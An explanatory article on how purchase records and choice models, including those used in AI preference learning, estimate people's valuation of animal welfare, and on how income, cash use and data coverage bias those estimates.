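# Wealth, food cultures and the value of animals inferred from purchase data

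## How purchases are read as valuations of animals

A market-revealed valuation of an animal is an estimate of how much a person values the animal, or how it is treated, based on what that person buys at given prices. Agricultural economists have made such estimates for decades, mostly for eggs and meat, to find out whether shoppers would cover the cost of better farming. Machine-learning researchers fit closely related models to records of human choices to teach AI systems what people want. An AI system could therefore learn from shopping records how much animals matter to people, but its estimate would depend on who the shoppers were, how much money they had and what the shops stocked.

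The method rests on revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson formalised in 1938. If a person could have had either of two things, the one they chose is evidence of what they prefer. The method is attractive because people can profess concern for animals without spending anything. Andersen (2008), in *Animal Welfare and Eggs*, cites a 2005 European survey in which more than 60% of respondents said they would pay extra for animal-friendly products, then checks what Danish households bought.

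Economists express the result in money. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to obtain something, such as cage-free eggs. Willingness to accept is the least money a person would take in return for losing it. Researchers seldom apply willingness to accept to animals, but Sakeni (2025) applied it in *Willingness to Accept to Reduce Animal Welfare by Removing the Ban*, which covers California, Massachusetts and Nevada, where state law bans eggs from caged hens. Egg buyers in the survey said how much they would have to save to support lifting the ban. The averages were $1.12, $1.07 and $1.27 a dozen, roughly a quarter of what people were paying.

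An earlier conference version, *Willingness to Accept to reduce animal welfare by removing the ban* (Sakeni, Penn and colleagues, 2025), had higher averages, between $1.71 and $1.85. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?*, a summary of that version for animal advocates, shows that the averages depend on how refusals are counted. Nearly a third of respondents would not vote to lift the ban for any saving. The researchers asked these people to guess what other residents would want, and including the guesses raised the state averages by 28 to 43 cents. People who refuse any saving have a strong view about hens that no dollar figure represents.

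When researchers ask, people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the gap tends to be wider for public goods than for ordinary purchases. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods*, a study of wetland conservation in northern Quebec, argues that part of the gap may come from how researchers designed their experiments. Shopping records reflect almost nothing but willingness to pay.

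Preference learning, the machine-learning side of the same work, fits a model of what people want to records of their choices or judgments. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how economists and computer scientists separately developed much the same mathematics for this. The largest published application they know of is a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, which Google's researchers fitted to 110 million trips. It estimates how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from the routes they took. A model of grocery shopping could include animals much as this one includes scenery, as one of many features of the things people choose.

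### A model of one carton of eggs

A simple choice model gives each product an appeal to the buyer:

appeal = *t* + (*c* × *w*) − (*m* × *p*)

Here *t* is taste, *w* is a score for the animal's treatment, *c* is the buyer's concern for the animal, and *p* is the price. The remaining term, *m*, is the marginal utility of money: how much one more dollar is worth to the buyer. Now compare two cartons that taste the same, one from badly treated hens (score *w*₀, price *p*₀) and one from better-treated hens (*w*₁, *p*₁). Taste cancels out. The buyer is indifferent when the extra concern satisfied equals the extra money given up, that is, when *c* × (*w*₁ − *w*₀) = *m* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀). The price difference at that point is the most the buyer would pay for the better treatment:

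willingness to pay = *c* × (*w*₁ − *w*₀) / *m*

A buyer's willingness to pay for a one-step improvement is *c* / *m*, where *c* is the buyer's concern and *m* is the marginal utility of money. Andersen uses the same ratio, with the buyer's liking for an egg label in place of concern.

In an invented example, a dozen eggs costs $3.00 from caged hens and $4.50 from cage-free hens. Both cartons score 5 for taste, and the hens' treatment scores 0 in a cage and 1 outside it. For a buyer who gives treatment a weight of *c* = 2 and money a weight of *m* = 1, the caged carton has an appeal of 5 + 0 − 3 = 2 and the cage-free carton has an appeal of 5 + 2 − 4.50 = 2.50, so the buyer chooses the cage-free eggs. The buyer is willing to pay 2 / 1, or $2.00 a dozen, for the better treatment, which covers the $1.50 premium. If the cage-free price rises to $5.50, that carton's appeal falls to 1.50 and the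 buyer chooses the caged eggs, despite caring about hens as much as before. An observer who saw both purchases would know only that the buyer's willingness to pay is between $1.50 and $2.50.

Real shoppers are less consistent than this, so the models add chance. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the version most common in AI research. It multiplies each option's appeal by a number for how consistent the chooser is, and the probability of choosing that option is proportional to the exponential of the result. With that number at 1, the buyer above takes the cage-free carton about 62% of the time at $4.50, half the time at $5.00 and 38% of the time at $5.50. Fitting the model means finding the values of *c* and *m* that make the recorded purchases most probable. The willingness to pay is then the premium at which the buyer is equally likely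 to choose either carton. Developers use a formula of the same family when they train chatbots on human feedback, where a person picks the better of two answers (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

Buyers may be willing to pay a lot because they care strongly about animals or because money matters little to them, and income enters the formula through the second reason. Andersen concedes that nobody can use these purchases to distinguish the two. Rawat and Rust make the more general point that many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, so researchers need extra assumptions to choose among them.

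Farmers Weekly's *Shoppers would pay more for higher-welfare meat, study finds* describes a real-world use of treatment scores like *w*. In a British study by Professor Bennett, experts scored farming systems from 0 to 100 on the animals' physical health, mental wellbeing and chances to behave naturally. The study linked these scores to what 3,000 households said they would pay. Ending the use of farrowing crates, which confine sows around the time they give birth, could raise the score for pork from 27 to 47, a change the study valued at £2.52 a kilogram. That is about 13 pence per point, which gives a real-world *c* / *m*, though one based on what people said rather than what they bought.

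### Meat, welfare premiums and pets

Someone who buys a pork chop for $6 shows that it is worth at least $6 to them after subtracting any unease about the pig. This sets only a loose upper limit on the unease. If the taste alone was worth $9, the unease could be anything up to $3. The purchase doesn't involve a choice between a better and a worse life for the pig, so *c* can't be inferred from it. Meat prices mostly reflect taste and the cost of production, so the fact that beef costs more than chicken doesn't show that people care more about cattle.

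Data on refusals to buy would help show how people value animals, since some people avoid buying meat out of concern for them. But sales data usually omit the decision to buy nothing, as Ribeiro, Gschwandtner and Revoredo-Giha (2025) note in *Combining Stated and Revealed Preferences for Valuing Attributes Associated with Organic Chicken*. For their study of British shoppers, they had to reconstruct these decisions by finding households that bought other things from a shop in a week when it sold chicken breast. Even this doesn't show why a household bought no chicken; for example, it may already have had some in the freezer.

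The formula requires two products that differ in how the animals lived and, ideally, in nothing else. Purchases in which people pay extra for better treatment come closest to this. Much of the evidence therefore concerns eggs, which shops sell side by side under labels for cages, barns, free range and organic farming.

A pet owner who pays a vet's bill is paying for the health and company of one particular animal. Many Americans own pets. *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics* (Carlier and Treich, 2020) cites figures of 48% of American households owning a dog and 38% a cat. A model that measured how much animals matter by this spending would put dogs and cats far above pigs. Much of that difference would come from owners' relationships with their pets, since an owner who spends thousands on their own dog may spend nothing on a neighbour's.

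### What else a premium pays for

In *Do Consumers Really Know What Cage-Free Is and What It Entails?*, Caputo, Staples and colleagues (2023) surveyed 961 American egg buyers. Of these, 64% said that more animal-friendly systems produce eggs that are healthier for people, although cage-free eggs have nearly the same nutritional value as eggs from caged hens. A review by the campaign group Compassion in Food Business (2026) finds that shoppers also credit higher-welfare eggs with better quality and taste. The surveyed buyers also picked the most and least important of 13 egg features. Price came first, then taste and safety. Animal welfare came sixth, and more buyers put it among their three least important features than among their three most important.

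A buyer who pays $1.50 more for eggs because they seem healthier leaves the same sales record as one who pays it out of concern for the hens. In the first case, *t* in the formula differs between the cartons, and a model that assumes *t* is the same for both will count the difference as concern for the hens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a model of preferences alone leaves out the reasons.

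Andersen found a way to pull two of the motives apart. The study matched 10,800 egg purchases by 844 Danish households, made between June 1999 and June 2000, with a later questionnaire about organic farming. Households that thought organic hens lived better valued organic eggs more highly, even after Andersen allowed for beliefs about food safety. The effect was 0.99 on the model's scale, against 0.91 for the belief that organic chicken was less likely to make people ill. Dividing by the money term gives about 2.6 and 2.4 kroner an egg. Those amounts look too large when a battery egg cost about one krone, and the estimate of the money term is imprecise, so the comparison is worth more than the levels. Concern for hens does seem to show up at the till, with worry about salmonella close behind it. (The questionnaire came two years after the purchases, and some households may have come to think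 well of organic hens because they already bought the eggs.)

Purchases also depend on how familiar shoppers are with a label. Danish free-range hens could go outdoors and barn hens could not, yet free-range eggs made up 10% of purchases and barn eggs 17%. Price does not fully explain the difference, because Andersen's simplest model accounts for price and still ranks free-range eggs below barn eggs. Andersen suspects that shoppers had trouble telling free-range eggs from the other kinds, whereas they knew the organic label from many other foods. A system that treated the model's figures as measures of concern for hens could therefore mistake confusion about a label for a preference for keeping hens indoors.

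Purchases can't show how much buyers care about animals when only one option is on sale. Caputo and colleagues count ten American states that were trying to phase out sales of caged eggs by 2026. Once a state completes the phase-out, everyone who buys eggs there buys cage-free ones, whether or not they care about hens.

The estimate also depends on the kind of data used. Ribeiro and colleagues estimated what British shoppers would pay for the organic label on chicken from a survey of 505 households, from the purchases of nearly 10,000 others, and from both datasets combined. The combined estimate was 9% above the survey estimate and 139% above the purchase estimate, so the survey estimate was a little over twice the purchase estimate. People may overstate their generosity in surveys. But the purchase estimate is not necessarily correct either, because the features of products in shops tend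 to come bundled together, which makes the effect of any one feature hard to isolate.

### Value to the buyer and value to the animal

Economists distinguish use value from non-use value. Use value is what a person gains from consuming a product, such as an omelette. Non-use value is what a person would pay for an outcome regardless of their own consumption, such as the survival of a whale species they will never see, or an end to cages for hens whose eggs they do not eat.

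Shopping records capture non-use value badly. People who eat no eggs buy none, so the records miss their concern for hens. They can also understate the concern of people who do eat eggs. Andersen explains that better treatment is a public good, which everyone who cares about hens can enjoy no matter who paid for it, so each buyer can leave the paying to others. This lowers the estimate of concern, while mistaken beliefs about health raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Surveys can also mix concern for hens with other motives. In the study of caged-egg bans that Faunalytics summarised, the saving people needed before they would vote to lift the ban was meant to measure how much they valued hen welfare, but it was smaller among people who ate more eggs.

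None of this measures what a hen's life is worth to her. In the formula, *w* describes how people treat her and *c* describes how much the buyer cares about that treatment. If *c* is zero, willingness to pay is zero, whatever she goes through. Carlier and Treich criticise economics for counting animal welfare only through human preferences, and propose that economists at least sometimes value it directly.

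Buyers also differ widely. Lusk (2018), in *Consumer Beliefs, Knowledge, and Willingness-to-Pay for Sustainability-Related Poultry Production Practices*, gave more than 2,000 American egg buyers simulated shopping choices and found a wide spread in what they would pay for cage-free eggs. Averages hide this variation. When Andersen fitted one figure to all 844 Danish households, the result implied that every household preferred battery eggs unless organic eggs were 0.47 kroner cheaper, although about a quarter of the purchases were organic. When Andersen let households differ in the model, the estimated share willing to pay extra for organic eggs was 35%.

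The single figure depended on which households were in the panel, how often each bought eggs, and how the model combined their purchases. Rawat makes the same observation about chatbots. Pooling many people's judgments applies an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many valuations into one, even if nobody chose it deliberately, so the result is not a neutral human preference. This leaves open whose valuation a model produces when it combines millions of purchases into one value for a hen or a pig.

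## How wealth enters the learned valuation

Wealth can give a buyer extra influence over a learned valuation in three ways. Richer people will usually pay more for the same improvement in a hen's life, because each dollar matters less to them. They also buy more, so they leave more records. And the phones, cards and online shops that create records reached richer people first. A developer who counts purchases and ignores dollar amounts removes some of the effect of income on prices, but still gives more influence to the people who appear most often in the data.

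### Equal concern at two incomes

Suppose two egg buyers care equally about hens, but one has an income of $80,000 a year and the other $4,000. Economists commonly assume that utility is logarithmic in income, which means that a 10% raise does a person the same amount of good at any income. Under this assumption, the marginal utility of money, *m*, is one divided by income, so a dollar is worth 20 times as much to the poorer buyer. Willingness to pay is concern divided by *m*, so if the richer buyer would pay $1.00 extra for a carton of cage-free eggs, the poorer buyer would pay $0.05, which is the same fraction of their income.

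Suppose the cage-free carton costs $0.50 more than the caged one. Only the richer buyer takes it. The poorer buyer looks indifferent to the hens, because someone with no concern for them would leave the same purchase record. Both would buy the cage-free eggs at a premium of $0.04, but if the shop never charges so small a premium, its purchase data can't show this.

With one buyer at $80,000 and four at $4,000, total willingness to pay is $1.20 a carton, and the rich buyer accounts for $1.00 of it, or 83%. A system that valued the hens' treatment by adding up these amounts would be using wealth weighting, which gives a person's valuation more influence because that person has more money to spend. Under person weighting, which gives each person's valuation the same influence, the rich buyer's share of the influence would be 20%.

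Davidson (2025), in *Incorporating Animal Welfare into Cost–Benefit Analysis*, describes the same effect in the method governments use to compare a policy's benefits with its costs. Two changes in welfare that seem equally large can receive very different money values, because wealthier people can afford to pay more. A person with no income has a willingness to pay of zero. Davidson points out that such a person could still name a sum they would accept as compensation for a harm, but shopping records contain no such sums.

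Willingness to pay seems to rise more slowly with income than the example assumes. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, collected 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 survey studies of ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature. Willingness to pay was about 0.6% higher when income was 1% higher (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 0.7%). Equal concern and logarithmic utility would give 1%. At 0.6%, the poorer buyer would pay about $0.17 extra for the better carton and would still turn down the $0.50 premium, while the rich buyer's share of total willingness to pay would fall from 83% to 60%. The 0.6% figure comes from what groups of people said about nature, so it is only a rough guide to what individuals pay for eggs.

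### Counting purchases instead of dollars

A system could count choices instead of adding up money, recording how often people pick the carton from better-treated hens. Each choice then counts once, so being willing to pay much more gives a buyer no extra influence. If the two cartons cost the same, both buyers in the example take the cage-free eggs and income makes no difference. Much of the human feedback used to train chatbots resembles this equal-price case, since the people who compare the answers don't pay for them.

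Income can still affect the learned valuation through the price. At a premium of $0.50, the buyers' incomes decide which carton each takes, and counting the choices equally doesn't remove that effect. A model can account for it by letting the marginal utility of money vary with income. If it uses a single *m* for everyone, it will attribute the poorer buyer's choice of caged eggs to a lack of concern.

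The estimate also depends on how many records each person has. Suppose the rich buyer logs five egg purchases and each of the four poorer buyers logs one. At the $0.50 premium, only the rich buyer chooses cage-free eggs, so they appear in five of the nine records (56%). Developers usually weight every record equally when fitting a choice model, so a model that fits one willingness to pay to all buyers puts it a little above $0.50. If the developer weights each person equally instead, only one buyer in five chose cage-free eggs, and the estimate falls below $0.50. The true average across the five people is $0.24.

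American payment data show a gap in the same direction, though a smaller one. O'Brien and Phelps (2026), in *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*, report on a Federal Reserve survey in which 6,079 people noted every payment they made over three days in October 2025. People in households with incomes under $25,000 averaged 31 payments a month, and those in households at $150,000 or more averaged 58. The poorer group also made more of its payments in cash, seven a month against five. Cash matters because a card company never sees a cash purchase, and a shop usually can't link one to a particular customer without something like a loyalty card. Without the cash payments, the averages are 24 and 53, a ratio of about 2.2 to one. At that ratio the rich buyer in the example would hold about 36% of the records instead of 56%. (The survey includes bills and transfers between people,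 so the ratio for groceries could be quite different.)

Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans use cash today than a decade ago* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 9,750 adults. In a typical week, 58% of adults in households earning $100,000 or more use no cash, compared with 24% in households earning less than $30,000. About a quarter of adults in the lower-income group use cash for all or almost all of their purchases. O'Brien and Phelps note that in 2016 people made about the same number of cash payments at every level of household income, so the share of purchases that leave an electronic trail now differs more by income than it did then.

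Developers can correct for heavy buyers if they know which customer made each purchase. *Open e-commerce 1.0, five years of crowdsourced U.S. Amazon purchase histories*, by Berke, Calacci and colleagues, presents more than 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 American Amazon customers, an average of about 360 each. According to *Evaluating Amazon Effects and the Limited Impact of COVID-19* (2025), each row is one purchase, with a code that links it to a user who also reported a household income group. A researcher could therefore give every user the same total influence, or fit a separate *m* for each income group. Neither correction is possible with sales records that have no customer codes.

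### People who leave no records

Reweighting can't correct for people who never appear in the data. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports International Telecommunication Union estimates that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. More than 95% of people aged 10 and over in high-income countries own a mobile phone, compared with 57% in low-income ones.

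Even people who are online may buy their food with cash at a market stall. According to the World Bank's *Mobile-Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025), 42% of adults in low- and middle-income countries paid a merchant digitally in 2024, in a shop or online. The share was 35% in 2021, so older datasets probably leave out more poor buyers than new ones. About 1.3 billion adults worldwide have no access to financial services. The World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* (2025) reports that within countries, poorer adults are less likely to own a phone, and that income affects smartphone ownership more than gender does.

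Even a digital payment may show only that someone paid a grocer $3, not whether they bought eggs or lentils. To learn about hens, a developer needs itemised receipts, and the payment figures don't show how many small merchants issue them.

Gaps in coverage multiply the other effects of wealth. Suppose the buyer at $80,000 and the four buyers at $4,000 care equally about hens, but the first lives in a high-income country and the others live in low-income countries. Suppose also that everyone who is online appears in the data. Rich buyers are 20% of the people but would, on average, be 42% of those in the data. If each rich buyer also logs five purchases for every one a poorer buyer logs, rich buyers supply 78% of the records. If the system then adds up willingness to pay across those records, at $1.00 and $0.05 a carton, rich buyers supply 99% of the total.

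### When wealth cancels out

That 99% sounds worse than it may turn out to be, because a rich buyer's money also inflates what they would pay for everything else. A dollar is worth *m* to a person whatever they spend it on. In dollars, the taste of a serving of meat is worth *t* / *m* to them, and a one-step improvement in how the animal lived is worth *c* / *m*. Dividing the second amount by the first gives

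(*c* / *m*) / (*t* / *m*) = *c* / *t*

and *m* has disappeared. The ratio *c* / *t* is the person's own tradeoff between animals and taste. If the person becomes richer and their tastes and concerns stay the same, both dollar amounts grow by the same factor and the tradeoff doesn't move.

For a group of people, a system that adds up dollar values gets

combined tradeoff = Σ(*w* × *c*) / Σ(*w* × *t*)

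where Σ means adding up over everyone and each person's weight *w* is 1 / *m*. Under logarithmic utility the weight is simply the person's income. Now suppose everyone has the same tradeoff, *r*, so that *c* = *r* × *t* for each person. The top of the fraction is then exactly *r* times the bottom, and the combined tradeoff is *r* whatever the weights are. Wealth weighting changes the combined tradeoff only where rich and poor people differ in their own tradeoffs. Even then, the result is an average of the individual tradeoffs, so it can't be higher than the highest or lower than the lowest.

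The table applies this to the rich buyer and four poorer ones. All five have a taste score of 2, and their concern for animals varies by row. The rich buyer has 20 times the weight of a poorer buyer in the money column and five times the weight in the purchases column.

| Concern for animals | Each person counts equally | Each purchase counts equally | Each dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
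| Everyone 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rich buyer 2, poorer buyers 1 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Rich buyer 1, poorer buyers 2 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

Wealth weighting can therefore make animals seem to matter more or less than they would if each person counted equally. The direction depends on whether richer people give animals more or less weight relative to taste than poorer people do, which is an empirical question.

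Wealth cancels when the system compares two things that the same people value, such as taste and the treatment of animals, but not when it compares animals with a fixed sum of money. Cage-free housing costs a farmer the same whoever eats the eggs, and a buyer who earns $4,000 a year faces the same $0.50 premium as a richer one. The two buyers at the start of this section could have identical values of *t* and *c*, and one of them would still buy caged eggs. If a system estimates whether people would cover the cost of better farming, income has its full effect on the estimate, even if rich and poor people make the same tradeoff between animals and taste.

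Willingness to pay also seems to rise with income faster for some goods than for others. Drupp and colleagues estimate rates from about 0.4 for water purification and waste treatment to about 0.9 for the spiritual and religious value of nature. At those rates, multiplying income by 20 would multiply willingness to pay for water purification by about three and for spiritual value by about 15. The estimates for single services rest on smaller groups of studies than the overall figure, so the exact gap is uncertain, but they suggest that people's tradeoffs change with income for at least some goods.

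### Estimating what a dollar is worth

A system needs *m* to recover people's concern for hens from their willingness to pay, since concern is willingness to pay multiplied by *m*. Economists need it too, mainly to set distributional weights, which are multipliers that offset differences in income. They usually use a single number, the elasticity of marginal utility, to describe how fast *m* falls as income rises. If income rises by 1%, *m* falls by about 1% with an elasticity of 1, which is the logarithmic case, and by about 2% with an elasticity of 2.

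Groom and Maddison (2015), in *Non-Identical Quadruplets*, estimate the elasticity of marginal utility for the United Kingdom with four methods. The first uses income tax rates and assumes that the government set them so that every taxpayer makes an equal sacrifice. Under that assumption, if the rich pay a larger share of their income, the size of the share implies how much less a pound matters to them. The second uses changes in how households spread their spending across years as interest rates change. The third uses consumer demand, usually for food, and compares how strongly purchases respond to income and to price. The fourth compares how satisfied people at different incomes say they are with their lives.

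*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) gives the best-known estimates from satisfaction data. It uses six large surveys, which together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, and each gave an elasticity between 1.19 and 1.34. Estimates from other methods agree less well. Pooled British and American estimates average about 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 to 2.05, but the individual results vary widely. Among those based on the timing of households' spending, 26% are above 5 and about 14% are negative. A negative elasticity would mean that money matters more to people as they get richer.

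These differences greatly change what a system would conclude about hens. Suppose it observes that the buyer at $80,000 will pay $1.00 extra for the better carton and the buyer at $4,000 will pay $0.05. The next table shows how much the poorer buyer would then seem to care.

| Elasticity of marginal utility | Worth of a dollar to the poorer buyer, compared with the richer | Poorer buyer's concern for hens, compared with the richer |
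|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 times | 0.3 times |
| 1 | 20 times | equal |
| 1.19 | 35 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.34 | 55 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.6 | 121 times | 6 times |

The same two purchasing patterns could arise whether the poorer buyer cares a third as much about hens as the richer buyer or six times as much.

The value of 0.6 in the first row comes from another way to estimate *m*, described by Hammitt (2026) in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*. This method assumes that some good matters equally to everyone and attributes all differences in willingness to pay for it to differences in *m*. Researchers have done this with small reductions in the risk of death. Applied to the figures for ecosystem services, the method would give an elasticity of about 0.6, well below what satisfaction surveys suggest. Either *m* falls more slowly than those surveys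 imply, or poorer people value nature more, relative to their other wants, than richer people do. For hens the method would be circular, because it would assume that rich and poor people care equally about them, when the system was supposed to find out whether they do.

Hammitt doubts that any of the methods can succeed without strong assumptions. Choices show which of two options a person prefers, but not by how much. The choice model for eggs has the same problem. If the developer doubles a buyer's *c*, *t* and *m*, and halves the number for how consistent the buyer is, the model gives every purchase the same probability as before. The developer can therefore estimate ratios such as *c* / *m* and *c* / *t* from purchases, but can't tell whether one buyer's dollar does more good than another's.

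Hammitt also objects to each of Groom and Maddison's methods except the one based on consumer demand. Satisfaction surveys work only if a step from 3 to 4 on the scale means the same as a step from 7 to 8, and means the same for everybody. Households may spread their spending evenly over time because they like a steady life, in which case their spending doesn't show how much an extra pound adds to their wellbeing. Governments set taxes to help the worst off and keep people in work, as well as to impose equal sacrifice.

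Some economists estimate the elasticity from how people deal with financial risk, and the philosophers John Broome and Matthew Adler answer part of the objection above by arguing that choices between gambles do measure wellbeing. They assume that people are neutral about risks to their wellbeing, so that a sure level of wellbeing is exactly as good as a gamble with the same average. This assumption makes the estimates meaningful, but it is philosophical, and no record of purchases could confirm it. Hammitt concludes that people have to choose the weights by judgment.

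That seems logically right, but it isn't a reason to leave the correction out. Treating a dollar as worth the same to everyone amounts to choosing an elasticity of zero. Few economists would defend zero as an estimate of how money affects people's lives, and all the averages above are far from zero.

### Different incomes in one household or country

Shopping records usually belong to a card or an account, and several people may eat the food bought with it. In the Amazon dataset, each user reports the income of the whole household. If a couple earn $60,000 and $20,000 but share all their money, a dollar is worth about the same to both, and the difference in their earnings doesn't affect *m*. The records then reflect a mixture of the two people's concern for animals, which may lean towards whoever does the shopping.

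If the couple keep their money separate, then under logarithmic utility a dollar is worth three times as much to the lower earner. If they cared equally, the lower earner would therefore pay a third as much for better eggs. A model that assigns both of them the household's $80,000 will underestimate *m* for each, and so underestimate how much each cares. It will estimate the lower earner's concern at a quarter of its true level and the higher earner's at three-quarters.

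Hammitt gives several reasons why two people with the same income can also differ in what a dollar is worth to them. Poor health can lower *m* because it limits what a person can enjoy buying, but large medical bills raise it. Older people are less likely to be supporting children, which lowers *m*. A correction based on income alone would not account for these differences, so a parent's tight budget might look like a lack of interest in hens.

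Using a country's average income can misstate what a dollar is worth to its people. If half the people in a country have $80,000 a year and half have $4,000, the average income is $42,000, and a developer who knows only which country a purchase came from might set *m* at 1 / 42,000 for everyone. Under logarithmic utility, the average of *m* is about 1 / 7,600, so the developer would understate the average value of a dollar by a factor of 5.5.

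Inequality can also make a whole country look less concerned about animals than it is. If everyone in that country and in another where each person has $42,000 cared equally about hens, people in the equal country would each pay up to $0.525 extra for a cage-free carton. At a premium of $0.50, they would all buy it. In the unequal country, the average willingness to pay would also be $0.525, but only the richer half would buy the carton, so judged by sales, people there would seem to care half as much. If willingness to pay rises with income at the slower rate that Drupp and colleagues found, inequality also lowers the average, from about $0.68 in the equal country to about $0.58 in the unequal one.

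## Whether richer buyers value animals more or less

People with more money tend to eat more meat and to pay more for eggs from better-treated hens. An AI system could infer from the meat that richer people care less about animals, and from the eggs that they care more. Both habits could also arise because a dollar matters less to richer people, regardless of how much they value animals.

Suppose a serving of meat costs $4, its taste gives a buyer 5 units of utility, and unease about the animal takes away 2. If the marginal utility of money is 1 per dollar, the net utility of buying the meat is 5 − 2 − 4 = −1, and the buyer doesn't buy it. If the buyer's income rises until the marginal utility of money is 0.5, the net utility becomes 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, and the same person buys the meat while feeling just as uneasy. So richer people may eat more meat without caring less about animals, and may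 pay a higher premium for cage-free eggs without caring more. Whether they value animals differently depends on whether people's tradeoff between animals and taste changes with income.

### Income and the number of animals eaten

Most studies of income and meat measure meat in kilograms, which hides the number of animals, because a kilogram of chicken takes far more animals to produce than a kilogram of beef. *A Beef with Growth?* (Olsson and Alexandrie, 2019), a bachelor's thesis in economics, instead uses farmed-animal life years, the total time animals must live on farms to produce what a person eats in a year. For the average American diet, it cites 3.3 years from chickens raised for meat, 1 from laying hens, 0.2 from pigs, 0.1 from beef cattle and 0.03 from dairy cows.

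They applied this measure to United Nations figures on meat, milk and egg consumption in 155 countries from 1992 to 2013. Rich and poor countries differ in religion, climate and much else, so simply comparing them would confuse the effects of these differences with those of income. The main models therefore use country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline, and estimate how each country's total changed as its income changed. This removes the influence of anything that stayed the same in a country over the period, but not of things that changed along with income, such as the price of chicken or the spread of supermarkets.

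When income per person rose by 1%, the average diet took roughly one to two more days of farmed-animal life a year. The thesis gives 112 to 216 days, but that is the change when income is multiplied by about 2.7. A doubling of income was associated with an extra 0.2 to 0.4 life years, compared with a sample average of 2.2. The estimate was about a quarter lower when the fixed-effects models also allowed for trends that all countries shared. In these models, each doubling of income adds the same amount, so going from $2,000 to $4,000 a person adds as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000, and an extra $1,000 adds less as a country gets richer.

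Chickens account for nearly all of the increase. In the models for single species, poultry raised for meat made up about 86% of it, laying hens 12% and pigs 3%. The change for cattle, sheep and goats was too small to distinguish from zero. Chickens dominate because they are small. In the United States, poultry makes up 36% of the weight of meat produced but 98.5% of the animals slaughtered. Olsson and Alexandrie used American figures to convert food into life years, and those figures may not suit farms elsewhere. They also left out fish.

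Economists more often describe the effect of income with an elasticity, the percentage by which demand rises when income rises by 1%. *The income elasticity of meat* (Gallet, 2010) pooled 3,357 such estimates from 393 studies. Olsson and Alexandrie report that the average was 0.90 for meat in general, 1.00 for beef, 0.82 for poultry, 0.80 for pork and 0.74 for lamb. Demand for beef rises by the largest percentage, but most of the extra animals are chickens. For the average diet in the 155 countries, a 10% rise in income would add about 0.012 life years of beef cattle and 0.13 of poultry, eleven times as much.

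Gallet's averages are hard to reconcile with Olsson and Alexandrie's thesis, whose results imply an income elasticity of about 0.3 for poultry in an average country and about zero for beef. The two needn't agree, because demand studies usually hold prices fixed and often compare households, while Olsson and Alexandrie followed whole countries over time. But for beef the gap is wide enough to leave the effect of income in doubt.

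Newer estimates suggest that income raises demand for animal foods much more in poorer regions. Roche, Comstock and Ecker (2025), in *The Future of Food Demand*, collected more than 13,000 income and price elasticities from 215 studies. For animal foods as a whole, they predict an income elasticity of 1.35 in Africa, 0.94 in Asia and Oceania, 0.84 in the Americas and 0.69 in Europe. If growth and population follow a middle path, they expect Europe's figure to fall to 0.38 by 2050, while Africa's stays near its present level. They attribute the fall to ageing populations and to people already eating about as much as they want.

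As countries get richer, demand for eggs and dairy may change differently from demand for meat. When Roche and colleagues modelled animal foods separately, elasticities were generally lower in richer countries, but those for eggs and dairy were higher there. They note that *Food for thought* (Bouyssou, Jensen and Yu, 2024) found the same pattern in a collection of more than 50,000 elasticities. If this pattern holds, growing wealth could keep increasing the number of laying hens after it has stopped increasing meat consumption by much.

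### Whether meat eating peaks

Meat eating might rise with income and then fall if concern for animals grew faster than the appetite for meat as people got richer. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after a similar proposal about income and inequality. Olsson and Alexandrie describe the dispute over whether meat consumption follows it. Frank reviewed the American evidence and gave reasons to expect a peak: rich societies can invest in meat substitutes, and concern for animals may be a luxury. Some surveys found more concern among people with higher incomes, but richer Americans still ate more meat, and Frank found no income above which demand for meat fell.

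Two studies of many countries found that meat consumption peaks as income rises. Cole and McCoskey used data from 1980 to 2009 and, in their fuller model, estimated the peak at an income of about $42,000 a person. Vranken and colleagues used data from 1970 to 2007 and estimated it at between about $40,000 and $61,000. These figures are in 2011 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. When Olsson and Alexandrie looked for a peak in animal life years instead of kilograms of meat, their estimates ranged from $66,500 to $115,500. Only about 2% of the countries in their data had reached even the lower figure by 2013.

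Some of the disagreement comes from the curve that researchers choose to fit. A quadratic curve that bends downwards always has a peak, even if meat eating only levels off, and that peak may be at a higher income than almost any country in the data has. Olsson and Alexandrie also fitted a logarithmic curve, which flattens but never falls, and it fitted the data better in all their fixed-effects models. The choice of measure matters too, because people who replace beef with chicken can eat less meat by weight but more animals.

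Even a real peak in meat consumption would be weak evidence of concern for animals. In an older study of 32 countries, Schroeder and colleagues found that demand for mutton, and eventually for poultry, fell as incomes rose. Shoppers who could afford it probably switched to meat they liked better, since concern for animals is unlikely to explain why they turned away from sheep and chickens in particular. The decline that Roche and colleagues project for Europe could also happen without people caring more about animals.

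### What richer shoppers pay for better treatment

Income affects what people say they would pay for farm animals to live better. Lagerkvist and Hess (2010), in *A meta-analysis of consumer willingness to pay for farm animal welfare*, combined 106 estimates from 24 studies and found that respondents' income and age both made a significant difference. Information about how the animals lived also changed the amounts, and people offered less when researchers suggested that the law should require better treatment.

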